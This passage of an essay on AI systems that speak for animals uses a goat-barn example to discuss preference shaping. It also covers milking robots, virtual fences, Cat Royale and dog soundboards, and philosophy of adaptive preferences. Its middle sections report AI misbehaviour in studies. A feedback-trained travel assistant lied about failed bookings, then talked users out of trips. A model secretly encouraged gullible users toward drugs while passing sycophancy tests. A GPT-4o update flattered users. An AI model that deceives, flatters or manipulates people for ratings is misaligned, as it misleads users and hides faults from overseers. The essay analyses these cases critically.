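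Scoring the AI over a short period doesn't solve the problem, because some kinds of influence raise its score immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins a click today but loses the user's trust later. An AI that counts only today's clicks will always choose it, while one that looks further ahead will not. Similarly, grain might settle restless goats within minutes, so an AI scored on the next hour would hand it out even if the goats then bleated more all week.

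### Who supplies the feedback?

A chatbot usually gets its ratings from the person it might influence. In the barn, the feeder changes the goats, but its score comes from the keeper or a sensor. The kind of feedback then determines which preferences in the goats are convenient.

| Training feedback | What raises the score | Convenient preference |
|---|---|---|
| The keeper's approval | Requests that the keeper is glad to read | Staying in, especially when the barn is short of staff |
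| Fewer complaints | Less bleating and fewer repeated requests | Asking for little, or asking quietly |
| Measured calm | Slow movement and a steady heart rate | Eating and lying down, and nothing exciting |

The goal of fewer complaints is the easiest to reach by neglect, because goats that have given up on the "yard" button complain as little as goats that are already outside. Measured calm is also a flawed goal, because a goat let out after a week indoors may run, jump and butt its neighbours, and a heart-rate sensor could record its best hour of the week as distress.

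Approval offers the AI a shortcut, which is to change the report and leave the goats alone. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on ratings can strengthen this tendency in language models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong.) In the idealised version of this training, the probability of each answer changes as follows:

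new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(*βr*)

Here *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose the AI describes an ambiguous morning as "content indoors" in 30% of its reports, and the keeper rates that wording one point higher than the alternative. The share rises to 54% with *β* at 1 and to 90% with *β* at 3. Even mildly biased ratings can have a large effect if the training is strong. But ratings cannot promote an answer that the model never gives, so the AI must have produced the slanted wording at least occasionally beforehand.

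Shapira and colleagues also tested several public reward models, which are programs that predict human ratings, on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's reply. For about 30–40% of the prompts, the reward models on average gave more points for agreeing with the user than for correcting them. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring answers, agreement increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. They suspect the bias is worst when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake. This could happen with a keeper who already believes the goats like the barn and who rates reports about what the goats like.

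The obvious safeguard against a slanted report is to check it against the log of button presses. An AI scored on the keeper's approval can then no longer raise its score by misreporting what the goats pressed, but it can still do so by changing what they press.

### What chatbots learned from their users

Something similar happened in an experiment with language models that are now far behind the best. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with a safety-trained version that behaved well in most of their tests. Over several rounds, the model talked to the simulated users, received ratings, and learned to produce more of what earned a thumbs-up.

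In one setting, the model acted as a travel assistant whose booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the travel assistant learned to talk people out of their trips instead, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York. Of all the results with language models, this comes closest to training a principal to want what is convenient, because the assistant tried to change what users wanted when it couldn't provide it.

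In another setting, users told the model about temptations such as taking drugs, and some gave good ratings when it encouraged them, so the model learned to do that. The researchers then made only 2% of users respond well to encouragement, and described those users as gullible or dependent. The model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. A barn AI might likewise find that grain works best on three greedy goats and train only those, and the herd's average behaviour would barely change.

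In the best-known case, the feedback came from real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

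OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the sycophantic update. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers said that something felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because those users had liked it.

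This was OpenAI's early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. It also describes a change in the AI, and nobody reported whether the users came to want different things during those few days. The episode does show how hard such a fault is to notice from the inside, because the approval that helped cause it also served as evidence that nothing was wrong. A keeper who is delighted with the morning reports would be no better placed to notice a fault than OpenAI was, and couldn't consult the goats the way OpenAI could consult experts.

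The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that training on human feedback may reward AI systems for manipulating users, but finds limited evidence on how much more manipulative they could become.

### Drift that nobody planned

Retraining can greatly change an AI and its animals through a series of small steps. Suppose the developers of the barn AI update it every month and treat the previous month's presses as the goats' true preferences. At first the goats press "yard" on 70% of mornings. Because the door seldom opens, that figure drops by a tenth of its value each month, and after a year it is 20%. The AI never plans ahead or tries to change a goat, and a developer who compares each month with the last sees only a small dip that could be due to the season.

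Initial scoring does not protect the animal here, because every update resets which preferences count as initial. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about people. Once an AI has changed someone's preferences, measuring them again will not undo the change, since that person may ask for more of the same.

Feedback from different groups can lead identical models to give different answers. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of identical language models feedback on the same political questions. One model's simulated audience was 90% Democrats and the other's was 90% Republicans. On new questions where the parties disagree, the paired models then chose different answers in 12% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of model. In a smaller test, this share rose from 21% to 33% as the number of simulated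 users grew from 10 to 50, even though the users' opinions were no more extreme. When both models learned from the whole population instead, the share was under 4%.

Törnberg and colleagues combined these results with an earlier experiment in which people's politics predicted which AI they chose. In their simulation of the whole cycle, models attracted like-minded users, learned from them and moved further apart. The farm, rather than the goats, chooses the AI that speaks for them. A farm with too few staff may well buy the system whose reports call for the least work. If that system then learns from the ratings of such farms, its reports will call for even less. Pooling feedback from many keepers would not help if nearly all found "stay in" convenient.

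This kind of loop doesn't always escalate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes research on how people's interests and media choices influence each other, and notes that other experiences can either weaken or strengthen the process. It also points out that a harmful pattern can develop while both the user and the system pursue goals that seem reasonable. In the barn, for example, the developers want accurate predictions, the keeper wants contented animals, and the goats want something to happen when they press a button.

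### How much do the objections rule out?

Critics could raise at least four objections to applying all this to animals. Each has different implications for the three ways a preference could be shaped: an operator's orders, the AI's own training, and drift through retraining.

The most damaging evidence, mainly from Williams and colleagues, comes from simulated users, who may be easier to manipulate than real ones. This weakens the evidence that an AI's own training could push it to shape the animal, but doesn't rule that out. The objection doesn't apply when an operator orders the shaping, or to drift, which doesn't require gullible users.

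Research on real users has since filled part of the gap. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's AI, Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were much lower when users had acted on the AI's advice and showed regret, but above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. So feedback can correct an influence that people notice and regret, but it rewards one they don't notice, and a goat is unlikely to notice that a feeder has trained it.

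Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard program for predicting human preferences, of the kind developers use in training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common risky answers were. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it would not stop an AI that had already started behaving this way.

Simulation can also prepare an AI to influence real animals. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Closed-loop Guidance of Fish Schools*, Shibayama and Kawashima (2026) trained an AI to control images of fish on a screen behind a tank. In training, a single moving point represented the live school, and 60% of the time it did not respond to the images even when they were close. Without further training, the AI then drew real rummy-nose tetras towards whichever end of the tank the researchers chose. An advocate could similarly learn to influence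 simulated goats and then apply the same policy in a real barn.

Short training horizons are a better defence. Williams and colleagues trained their model on conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten, the training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour. An AI that learned only from each day's score would never begin the ten days of unrewarded training in the goat example. Short horizons therefore block the route through the AI's own training where shaping goes unrewarded at first, but not where grain calms the animal immediately. They don't block the other two routes, because drift involves no planning and an operator can set a long-term goal. The machine-teaching algorithm in the HABITS mouse cages chose only the next trial, but it could lead a mouse to a distant target because people had set that target.

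An AI's control over animals can be weak. In the fish experiment, with three fish and the best display settings, the school spent about 29% of its time near the chosen end and 7% near the other. With eight fish, the figures were 21% and 11%. Using several independent virtual fish did not improve the result. If an AI has only a screen or a loudspeaker and the animals can leave, its influence may be too weak for either an operator's orders or its own training to change them much.

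In a barn with a feeder, the same objection mostly means that shaping takes longer to overtake honest service. If the ten days of grain work only half as well, the goats ask to stay in on half of the mornings and to go to the yard on the rest. The AI averages 0.65 points a day after that, and shaping still beats honest service over 30 days, by 13 points to 9. Shaping takes the lead on the 19th day instead of the 15th. Drift can happen with even less control, because small changes add up from one update to the next.

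The strongest objection is that today's animal AI doesn't learn from animals' reactions. Systems such as NatureLM-audio learn to label recordings, and they don't score higher when an animal wants less, so their training can't push them to shape animals' preferences. Drift could still occur if developers retrain a system on animals that its outputs have affected, and an operator could still shape animals' preferences by connecting the system to a feeder.

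A slanted report could also start the drift. An advocate that writes to the keeper in plain English needs a language model, and developers commonly train those on human ratings. If the ratings teach it to lean towards what the keeper hopes to hear, the keeper will leave the yard door shut more often when the goats press "yard", and the goats will gradually stop pressing it, which is called extinction. The AI would then have shaped the goats' behaviour even though its training never scored anything a goat did.

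An AI can also be trained on live animals' reactions. Nishii and Kawashima (2026), in *Controlling Fish Schools via Reinforcement Learning of Virtual Fish Movement*, describe an experiment from 2017–18 in which an AI controlled virtual fish on a screen. It practised in simulation, then learned from three live tetras for 1,800 one-second steps, with a reward that depended on where they swam. Afterwards, the school's average position differed by 17% of the tank's width depending on which way the AI was trying to lead it. The difference was 10% when the virtual fish waited at the chosen end, and almost zero when the screen showed no fish. The training rewarded the AI for changing the tetras' behaviour, though the AI did not interpret what they wanted.

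Shibayama and Kawashima considered it impractical to do all the training with live animals, because their method needed about a million steps. Fish in one tank would take about two weeks of continuous sessions to provide that many. Automated housing makes training at this scale more practical, since a hundred HABITS cages would produce a million trials in under eleven days at the rate mice worked in them.

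## Do existing machines already shape the choices they record?

Outside the laboratory, several kinds of machine already record what animals choose while rewarding or punishing them. Milking robots give cows feed, word buttons get dogs a walk, and virtual fences give cattle electric shocks. In one art project, a robot arm changed the games it offered three cats according to how much they seemed to enjoy them. People often treat these machines' records as evidence of what the animals want, although none of the machines is an advocate.

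### Cows that come for the feed

In voluntary milking, a robot milks any cow that walks into it. Prescott, Mottram and Webster, who studied the idea in Britain in the 1990s, described it as a system in which cows "can choose to be milked when they want". The farmer no longer has to fetch the herd at fixed hours, and may also have more milk to sell, because milking a cow three or more times a day can raise her yield by 10 to 15%. But the system works only if the cows come often enough.

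In *Relative motivations of dairy-cows to be milked or fed in a Y-maze* (1998), the same researchers tested why cows might come. Five times a day, 12 cows entered a Y-shaped passage and chose whether to be milked. The six high-yielding cows, which gave about 34 litres a day, chose milking 3.3 times a day on average. The six low-yielding cows, which gave about 14 litres, chose it 2.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers then let six high-yielding cows choose between being milked and eating a third of a kilogram of pelleted feed, the cows chose the feed every time.

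In the last experiment, 12 cows had free access to a milking robot for 15 hours a day, first without feed in the robot and then with it.

| Cows | Milkings per day without feed | Milkings per day with feed |
|---|---|---|
| High-yielding | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Low-yielding | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Only the increase among the high-yielding cows was statistically significant. Without feed, some cows never came, while one came about four times a day. The researchers concluded that individual cows may find milking rewarding or unpleasant, but their motivation to be milked is generally weak.

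If nothing else changed between the two conditions, feed accounted for about 70% of the high-yielding cows' visits. An AI that took every visit as a request to be milked would be wrong most of the time. The high-yielding cows still chose milking about two thirds of the time in the passage, where they got no feed either way, so they didn't necessarily dislike it. They may not have wanted it enough to walk to the robot.

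In another paper, published online in 2021, Prescott and colleagues call food a robust way of "luring cows into the system". They add that farmers can lay out a farm so that cows must pass through the robot to reach food. We can then learn even less from a visit, because a hungry cow has no other way to get to the food.

These experiments involved few cows, and farmers have since bred cows to give more milk. A fuller udder might make a cow more willing to visit the robot, although yield made no clear difference to the cows' choices when there was no feed.

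### Cat Royale

The British group Blast Theory made the artwork Cat Royale with researchers at the University of Nottingham and elsewhere to get audiences thinking about whether to trust robots with those they love. Three cats, Clover, Pumpkin and Ghostbuster, spent six hours a day for 12 days in a luxurious enclosure with a robot arm at its centre. The arm dangled toys, dropped balls down a chute and offered treats, more than 500 times in all.

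Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans*, describe how the team chose each game:

1. About six minutes after the previous game, a program called the decision engine proposed a new one for a particular cat.
2. The lead artist approved the proposal or asked for another.
3. An operator ran the arm, which moved only while the operator held down a button.
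4. The artists, watching through one-way glass, scored each cat's play from 0, for a cat that showed no interest or retreated, to 5, for one that played enthusiastically and moved around.
5. The scores went back into the decision engine, which learned which games each cat played with most.

The engine mostly tried games at random early on, then increasingly repeated the ones that had scored well. *Cat Royale* (Adams, Tandavanitj and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 50 different games. If the engine had spread 500 offers evenly, each cat would have been offered each game only three or four times. A game that a sleepy cat ignored twice might therefore have had little chance of becoming a favourite.

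The engine's score was supposed to represent happiness, and people watching the video in Brisbane saw captions such as one saying that Pumpkin's happiness had risen by 2%. The project's animal researchers doubted that such a simple measure was valid. *Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space* (Benford, Schneiders and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team settled on the play scale because the AI's task was to make the cats happy by playing with them. The choice was reasonable for that task, but it meant that other kinds of happiness counted for little. One afternoon, Ghostbuster attacked a feather toy called the helicopter and his happiness score rose by 3%. Clover watched the whole game from a den near the ceiling. She may have enjoyed herself just as much, but the scale ranks watching below playing.

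The feather helicopter became one of the cats' favourites, according to the engine. The team did not set out to test the engine's accuracy, so we don't know whether the cats liked the toy from the start or grew to like it as it kept coming back. The cats did become more confident and assertive with the toys. On the tenth day, Clover found that she could overpower the arm by pulling from a certain angle. She eventually dragged away the orange bird, which presumably taught her that pulling hard was worthwhile.

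The artists often overruled the engine, rejecting 226 of its proposals for reasons such as a stuck ball, a game that had come up too often or a cat that had already eaten enough treats. Without these vetoes, the engine might have drifted towards meat sticks, which easily hold a cat's attention. But each veto also left the engine with less data about the rejected game. The artists were also making a film and wanted games that would entertain an audience as well as please the cats, so their choices could have favoured play that looked good on camera.

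The team also used a check that didn't depend on play. A welfare officer rated each cat's stress every 15 minutes from its face, posture and voice, and the team discussed the officer's observations at a daily meeting. The cats showed no signs of stress. They could retreat to high perches and dens, but the door stayed shut during each three-hour session because the area outside was unsafe. One of the project's ethics committees asked what should happen if a cat got bored and wanted to leave. The officer or the owner could take it out, but the engine had no game that would let it leave.

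The engine chose one game at a time. A similar program that planned months ahead could have an incentive to influence what the cat wants, because a cat that had learned to love one cheap toy would be easy to please.

### Asking from someone else's list

The cats could only respond to offers, but a dog with word buttons can start the exchange. Its owner records words such as "outside" or "play" on the buttons and usually teaches them by "modelling". Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024) explain this method in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?* The owner repeatedly presses a button and carries out the matching action, such as opening the door. When the dog presses a button, the owner also carries out the matching action, even if the press was an accident. This rewards the dog with a walk or a game, and gives the owner something that feels like conversation.

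Owners also decide which words the dog has. A board with a "love you" button but no "leave me alone" button can produce a record full of affection with no refusals. An owner who tires of hearing "outside" at five in the morning can remove the button, and the requests will disappear from the record even though the dog still wants to go out. The goats' two buttons have the same limitation, because a goat that wants its kid back can press only "yard" or "stay in".

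Rossano's group in San Diego tried to avoid giving dogs other clues when testing their responses to the words. With 30 dogs, a researcher pressed buttons with stickers over their labels, without knowing or hearing which word each one played. The owner sat nearby in a sleep mask and headphones. After "play" or "outside", the odds that a dog would do something fitting, such as pick up a toy or go to the door, were about seven times the average across the three words tested. Words for food had no clear effect, possibly because the dogs were full or didn't expect a meal at that hour. Results were similar for another 29 dogs tested by their own owners.

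This was good evidence that the dogs had learned what usually follows certain words, but it didn't test what they meant when they pressed the buttons themselves. To study that, the group analysed records that owners had entered in an app over 21 months. *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations* (2024), by Bastos, Houghton and colleagues, covers about 195,000 instances of button pressing by 152 dogs. How often owners pressed a button barely predicted how often their dogs did. Some pairs, such as a food button with a play button, came up more often than chance would predict, even though every board had its own layout.

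The paper leaves open whether dogs understand the words they press. Rossano told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) that non-random presses can have many causes and that several dogs in the study did press at random. Yet in UC San Diego's *Dogs Use Two-Word Button Combos to Communicate, Study Shows*, he says the dogs press buttons purposefully to express their desires and needs. That may be true of many of the dogs, but the data can't establish it. A dog could press "food" and "play" often because both have brought pleasant results, without having a particular result in mind.

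A better test would change the dog's situation and see whether its presses change to match, for instance whether it presses "play" when its ball is out of reach and "outside" when the door is shut. When the experiment on comprehension came out, Rossano told Salon (2024) that papers on this kind of question were under review. There was already some evidence from two professionally trained dogs. One, Sofia, reliably pressed keys to ask for things like a walk or play. When using their keys, both she and the other dog, Laila, took account of what a person could see. Sofia's trainer had first taught her to tap the keys on command, so an animal can learn a signal entirely through training and still use it to ask for something it wants.

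Other researchers worry about how people interpret the buttons. *Talking Dogs* discusses a video in which a dog presses "pool" and "mad", and its trainer explains that the pool is broken. The dog stands steadily and moves slowly, and without the trainer's commentary a viewer would have little reason to think it was angry. *Let's talk about "talking" dogs!* (Lenkei, Pérez Fraga and colleagues, 2025) points out that one research group studying the buttons teamed up with the buttons' largest manufacturer. That is a good reason to want independent tests, though it doesn't make the group's findings wrong.

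Dogs may also have trouble hearing the buttons properly. *Sound quality impacts dogs' ability to recognize and respond to playback words* reports that dogs followed trained commands best when a person spoke them, less well through a loudspeaker and worst through a button device. Bastos and colleagues found no such difference between spoken words and buttons, though all the dogs in their study already had buttons at home.

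Google, the Georgia Institute of Technology and the Wild Dolphin Project are developing a system for wild dolphins based on a similar idea. Smithsonian Magazine describes the system, CHAT (Cetacean Hearing Augmentation Telemetry), as a wearable device for divers. Two divers swim near a dolphin and pass an object such as seagrass back and forth, playing an invented whistle each time to "ask" for it. If the dolphin copies the whistle, it gets the seagrass. According to Maginative's *With DolphinGemma, Google is Trying to Decode Dolphin Language Using AI*, CHAT uses a Pixel 9 phone, identifies the copied whistle and alerts the researchers so they can respond.

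DolphinGemma, Google's language model for dolphin sounds, predicts which sounds are likely to come next in a sequence. Scientific American reports that its training data came from the Wild Dolphin Project, which has studied Atlantic spotted dolphins for 40 years. Researchers hope the model will reveal patterns in the dolphins' own communication, whereas CHAT gives dolphins a few new sounds that people already understand.

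CHAT's vocabulary covers things divers can easily carry, such as scarves, seagrass and sargassum (a floating seaweed). A dolphin might learn to ask for any of these, but it would have no whistle for "turn off the engine". The researchers hope only for a basic shared vocabulary, and a wild dolphin that dislikes the game can swim away. The risk would grow if people treated the requests as a summary of what dolphins want. If dolphins began using CHAT's invented whistles among themselves, and later versions of DolphinGemma learned from recordings of them, the model could also treat a human invention as natural dolphin communication.

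### Fences made of sound

Virtual fences keep cattle in place without posts or wire. The farmer draws a boundary in a phone app, and each animal wears a collar that tracks its position by satellite. Farmers save on fencing and labour and can move the herd to fresh grass by redrawing the boundary.

*Behavior Classification of Cattle in a Virtual Fencing System* describes how a collar made by the company Nofence responds when an animal approaches the boundary. The collar plays a series of tones that rise in pitch for 5 to 20 seconds. If the animal turns back, nothing more happens. If it keeps going, the collar gives it a one-second electric shock, followed by up to two more if it doesn't stop, slow down or turn. After the third shock, the system registers an escape and notifies the owner.

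Cattle usually learn quickly to turn at a virtual fence's sound. *Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake* reports on 32 dairy cows, half of which moved to a new plot weekly and half daily.

| Group | Sound warnings per cow per day | Shocks per cow per day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly move, during training | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| Weekly move, fourth week | 6.4 | 0.18 |
| Daily move, during training | 8.9 | 1.4 |
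| Daily move, fourth week | 14.1 | 0.18 |

By the fourth week, the average cow was getting a shock about once every five or six days, but cows with a new plot each day were still setting off about 14 warnings a day. Someone who looked only at the shocks would miss the information in the warnings and might conclude that the cows had lost interest in leaving. The cows may have wanted the grass on the other side, or their plots may have been so small that they were never far from the edge.

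The collar also collects the data that people might use to judge what the cattle like. According to *Training Rarámuri Criollo Cattle to Virtual Fencing in a Chaparral Rangeland*, Nofence collars transmit each animal's position and movements, usually every 15 minutes. On a map of these positions, a trained herd will seem to prefer the area inside the boundary. An AI advocate would need to know where the boundary had been and how often each animal had approached it before inferring the herd's preferences. It would also have to look at individuals, because cattle differ in how they learn the system, as *Animal Individual Factors Dictate Learning Strategy* explains.

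*Some attributes of pasture-based systems as they relate to dairy cow welfare* describes virtual fencing as training by punishment, in which a sound or vibration warns of a shock. Unpleasant sounds without shocks appear to be ineffective, as do systems based on rewards. A trained animal can avoid nearly all the shocks, so the practice is less harsh than it may first seem, but the animal's calm depends on having learned that a shock can follow the warning.

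A low number of shocks is therefore weak evidence of good welfare. Researchers also use measures that can't improve just because a cow has learned to turn round. For example, *Welfare indicators for young dairy heifers managed with virtual fencing* (Liffen, Vaccargiu and colleagues, 2026) tracked body weight, behaviour and the stress hormone cortisol in hair over 110 days. It compared 15 young cows behind a virtual fence with 15 behind an ordinary electric one, which is fairer than using cows in an open field, since few farmers would leave their cattle unfenced.

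### More control, within limits

Defenders can argue that such machines give animals more control over their day. A cow with a milking robot can at least decide when to be milked, rather than keeping to the farmer's hours as in an ordinary dairy. Bastos and colleagues suggest that buttons may give dogs more control over their lives. *Animal Welfare, Agency, and Animal–Computer Interaction* adds that such devices can let animals communicate preferences in ways they couldn't naturally. It cites touchscreen tests with black bears and turtles, and notes that a screen may be less likely than a person to nudge an animal towards a particular answer.

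This is a good argument, and it doesn't require anyone to interpret the signals correctly. If pressing "outside" reliably opens the door, a dog can use the button to get out, whatever the word means to it. Control can also be valuable in itself. The deaf finches sang more if their notes could switch off the light, which suggests this. So an animal may benefit from a machine even if the machine's records are poor evidence of what the animal wants.

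But the benefit depends on what happens when the animal refuses. The cats in Cat Royale always had food and water, so they missed only a game if they ignored the robot. A cow that must pass through the milking robot to reach food can't refuse for long, and a cow that ignores a virtual fence gets a shock. The benefit also depends on whether the animal keeps its old ways of asking. Lenkei and colleagues mention the concern that owners may rely on buttons instead of paying attention to a dog's natural signals. A dog that used to get out by scratching at the door has gained little if its owner now waits for it to press "outside".

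### Which parts of the loop already exist

The systems differ mainly in who interprets the animal's behaviour and in whether the machine learns from the animal's reaction.

| System | Who or what interprets the behaviour? | Does the result train the animal? | Does the machine learn from the animal's reaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milking robot | The farmer, if anyone treats visits as requests | Yes, with feed | No, in the 1998 experiments |
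| Cat Royale | Artists, who score the cats' play | Probably, as Clover's toy-pulling suggests | Yes, from the artists' scores |
| Dog buttons | The owner | Yes, with walks, food and play | No, but the owner may change the buttons |
| CHAT | A program that recognises copied whistles | That is the aim | No, as described |
| Virtual fence | A collar that tracks position | Yes, with warnings and shocks | No, as described |

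Cat Royale had the most complete loop, but people scored the cats and could veto every game. The engine had no keeper to persuade, and it ran for only 12 days. The HABITS mouse cages were more automated and ran for longer, but the program taught the mice a task that researchers had set and was not used to find out what the mice wanted.

Companies could add some of the missing parts with existing technology. Researchers already use machine learning to classify the behaviour of cattle wearing virtual-fence collars. If a company treated grazing and lying down as signs of contentment, it could train an AI to move the boundary in whatever way increased those behaviours. The AI might move the cattle to better pasture, or it might get them to lie down more by making them give up testing the fence.

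## Should an advocate honour a preference that has been shaped?

Suppose the feeder has worked so well that the goats now value the barn itself. On dry mornings, with the yard door open and no grain in sight, they stay inside. Reading their presses as a preference for the barn is no longer a mistake. An AI advocate could act on this preference like any other, or discount it because of how the goats came to have it.

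Philosophers discuss the human version of this problem as one of adaptive preferences, which people form in response to restricted options, for instance when they stop wanting what they can't have. The National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011) describes how a confined person may change her desires to fit her situation and then believe she is doing well. Most of this literature is about oppressed people, particularly poor women, and some of it applies to goats better than the rest.

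### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term with a fable in which a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), he uses the fable to argue against a version of utilitarianism that judges a choice by whether it satisfies wants. A utilitarian of this kind would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, because he doesn't want them. But the fox calls them sour only because he is convinced that he will never get them, so his preference can hardly justify withholding them. A keeper who never opens the yard, and then cites the goats' lack of interest as a reason to leave it shut, reasons like this utilitarian.

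The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* argues that if preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so we could not use the rule of satisfying preferences to decide what to do. It adds that changing a desire to fit the world would also be just as good as changing the world to fit the desire. An AI that scores a point for every granted request treats the two as equal.

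Elster defines adaptive preferences narrowly. The fox's change of mind is an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum writes that Elster excludes desires that change through learning and desires that someone else has induced by deliberate manipulation. He distrusts adaptive preferences because they arise without the person's control or awareness, and contrasts them with autonomous preferences, which the person has thought about and at least endorsed.

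By this definition, goats that an operator has trained with grain don't have an adaptive preference, because the operator manipulated them. If the AI found the feeder timing through its own training, nobody deliberately manipulated the goats, and the case falls between Elster's categories. Goats that have stopped pressing "yard" because the door never opens are closer to the fox. But the fox has changed his mind about the grapes, whereas the goats may only have learned, correctly, that pressing is useless.

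Elster also proposes a check that does not require the animal to think about its wants. If someone wants to do something and is free to do it or not, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. A keeper could apply this by leaving the door open. But the check is weak. The battery hens that at first chose a cage over an outdoor run were free to go either way, and their past still influenced them. A keeper can also use grain to train a goat that is free to leave at any time.

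### Widows who did not complain

The economist Amartya Sen argues that people can be deprived of things they never wanted. His best-known example is a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In it, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows, although the widows tended to be worse off in both health and nutrition. An advocate that aimed to reduce complaints would have concluded that the widows needed less help than the widowers.

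Nussbaum met a similar attitude among women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme taught them to see their situation differently. Afterwards they protested to the local government and asked for water, electricity and a health visitor. Their discontent rose while their lives improved, so an advocate that measured harm by complaints would have counted the programme as a failure.

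Nussbaum thinks that Elster distrusts adaptation too much. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, and she gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world. These changes resemble the fox's, and people are often better off for them. In her view, we should worry when people stop wanting something central to a good human life, or never learn to want it. To tell the difference, we need an account of what is central. She offers the capabilities approach, a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, including health, bodily integrity and relationships with others. Applied to the barn, the approach would give us more reason to worry about a goat that no longer tries to go outdoors than about one that no longer tries to climb onto the feed store.

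She still gives weight to what people want, and it matters to her that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not choose to go back. People's desires deserve weight, she writes, because people are active and striving, and not "a passive herd or flock". She has since dropped that comparison. In an interview with Boston Review, she says that animals are not passive and constantly show what they want.

Nussbaum's 2023 book *Justice for Animals* extends the capabilities approach to every creature that can feel. Chicago magazine's *Bless the Beasts* quotes its principle that each such creature should have the opportunity to flourish in the form of life characteristic of its kind. Her *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) lists some of what this involves, including physical activity and the chance to enjoy light and air. An animal may be content without these things. In *The Moral Status of Animals* (2006),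 Nussbaum points out that animals kept in small cages all their lives probably can't dream of moving freely. She thinks that even comfortable immobility would wrong a horse, an elephant or a gorilla.

One idea in the newer book applies less well to animals whose preferences have been shaped. The New Atlantis' *Nature, Toothless and Declawed* quotes Nussbaum as saying that injustice centrally involves wrongly blocking a creature's significant striving. If the feeder has trained the goats out of wanting the yard, they are no longer striving for it. We could reply that the training itself blocked a striving they had at the time, but this doesn't cover kids born to mothers that already stay indoors. For them, the objection has to rest on what goats need.

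### Making the best of bad options

The philosopher Serene Khader also bases her account on flourishing, but she thinks earlier writers underestimated deprived people. She denies that their preferences must be irrational or unconscious. She defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we believe the person might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes this definition in its review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*.

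The first two parts of the definition apply easily to goats. The third applies only in part, because a keeper can't reason with a goat but can give it several weeks' access to a good yard.

Khader also lists three mistakes that outsiders make about deprived people, and an advocate could make all of them about goats. First, the advocate may mistake making the best of a bad situation for an overall preference. A goat that avoids a muddy yard with no shelter hasn't shown that it would avoid a better one. Second, the advocate may overlook a forced trade-off. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because she could lose her husband's income and her physical safety if she refuses unprotected sex. A low-ranking goat may stay indoors because a stronger one guards the gate. Third, the advocate may mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation. A kind person might drag a goat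 out of the shade because people enjoy the sun.

The reviewer asks why we should call such preferences adaptive at all when the only thing wrong is the range of options. This criticism is fair and matters in practice, because an advocate that finds bad options should ask for better ones and leave the goat's preferences alone. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) makes a similar criticism of Sen and Nussbaum's whole line of argument. It argues that they misunderstand what a preference is, and that a theory based on satisfying preferences can easily explain why poor women are badly off. An advocate could adopt this defence by asking what the goats would choose from a wider range of options. That would deal with the muddy yard and the bully at the gate, but not with goats that would now refuse even an excellent yard because of the grain they once received.

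### Wants without second thoughts

Elster's ideal of autonomy requires that a person be able to examine a desire and endorse it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to say more exactly what goes wrong when someone can't. He blames covert influence, where a preference has an explanation that the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour if he realises that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. Someone who knowingly trims her ambitions to fit her circumstances isn't covertly influenced. Colburn rejects the simpler idea that any unconscious influence is bad, since hunger and the wish to sleep would then count against our autonomy.

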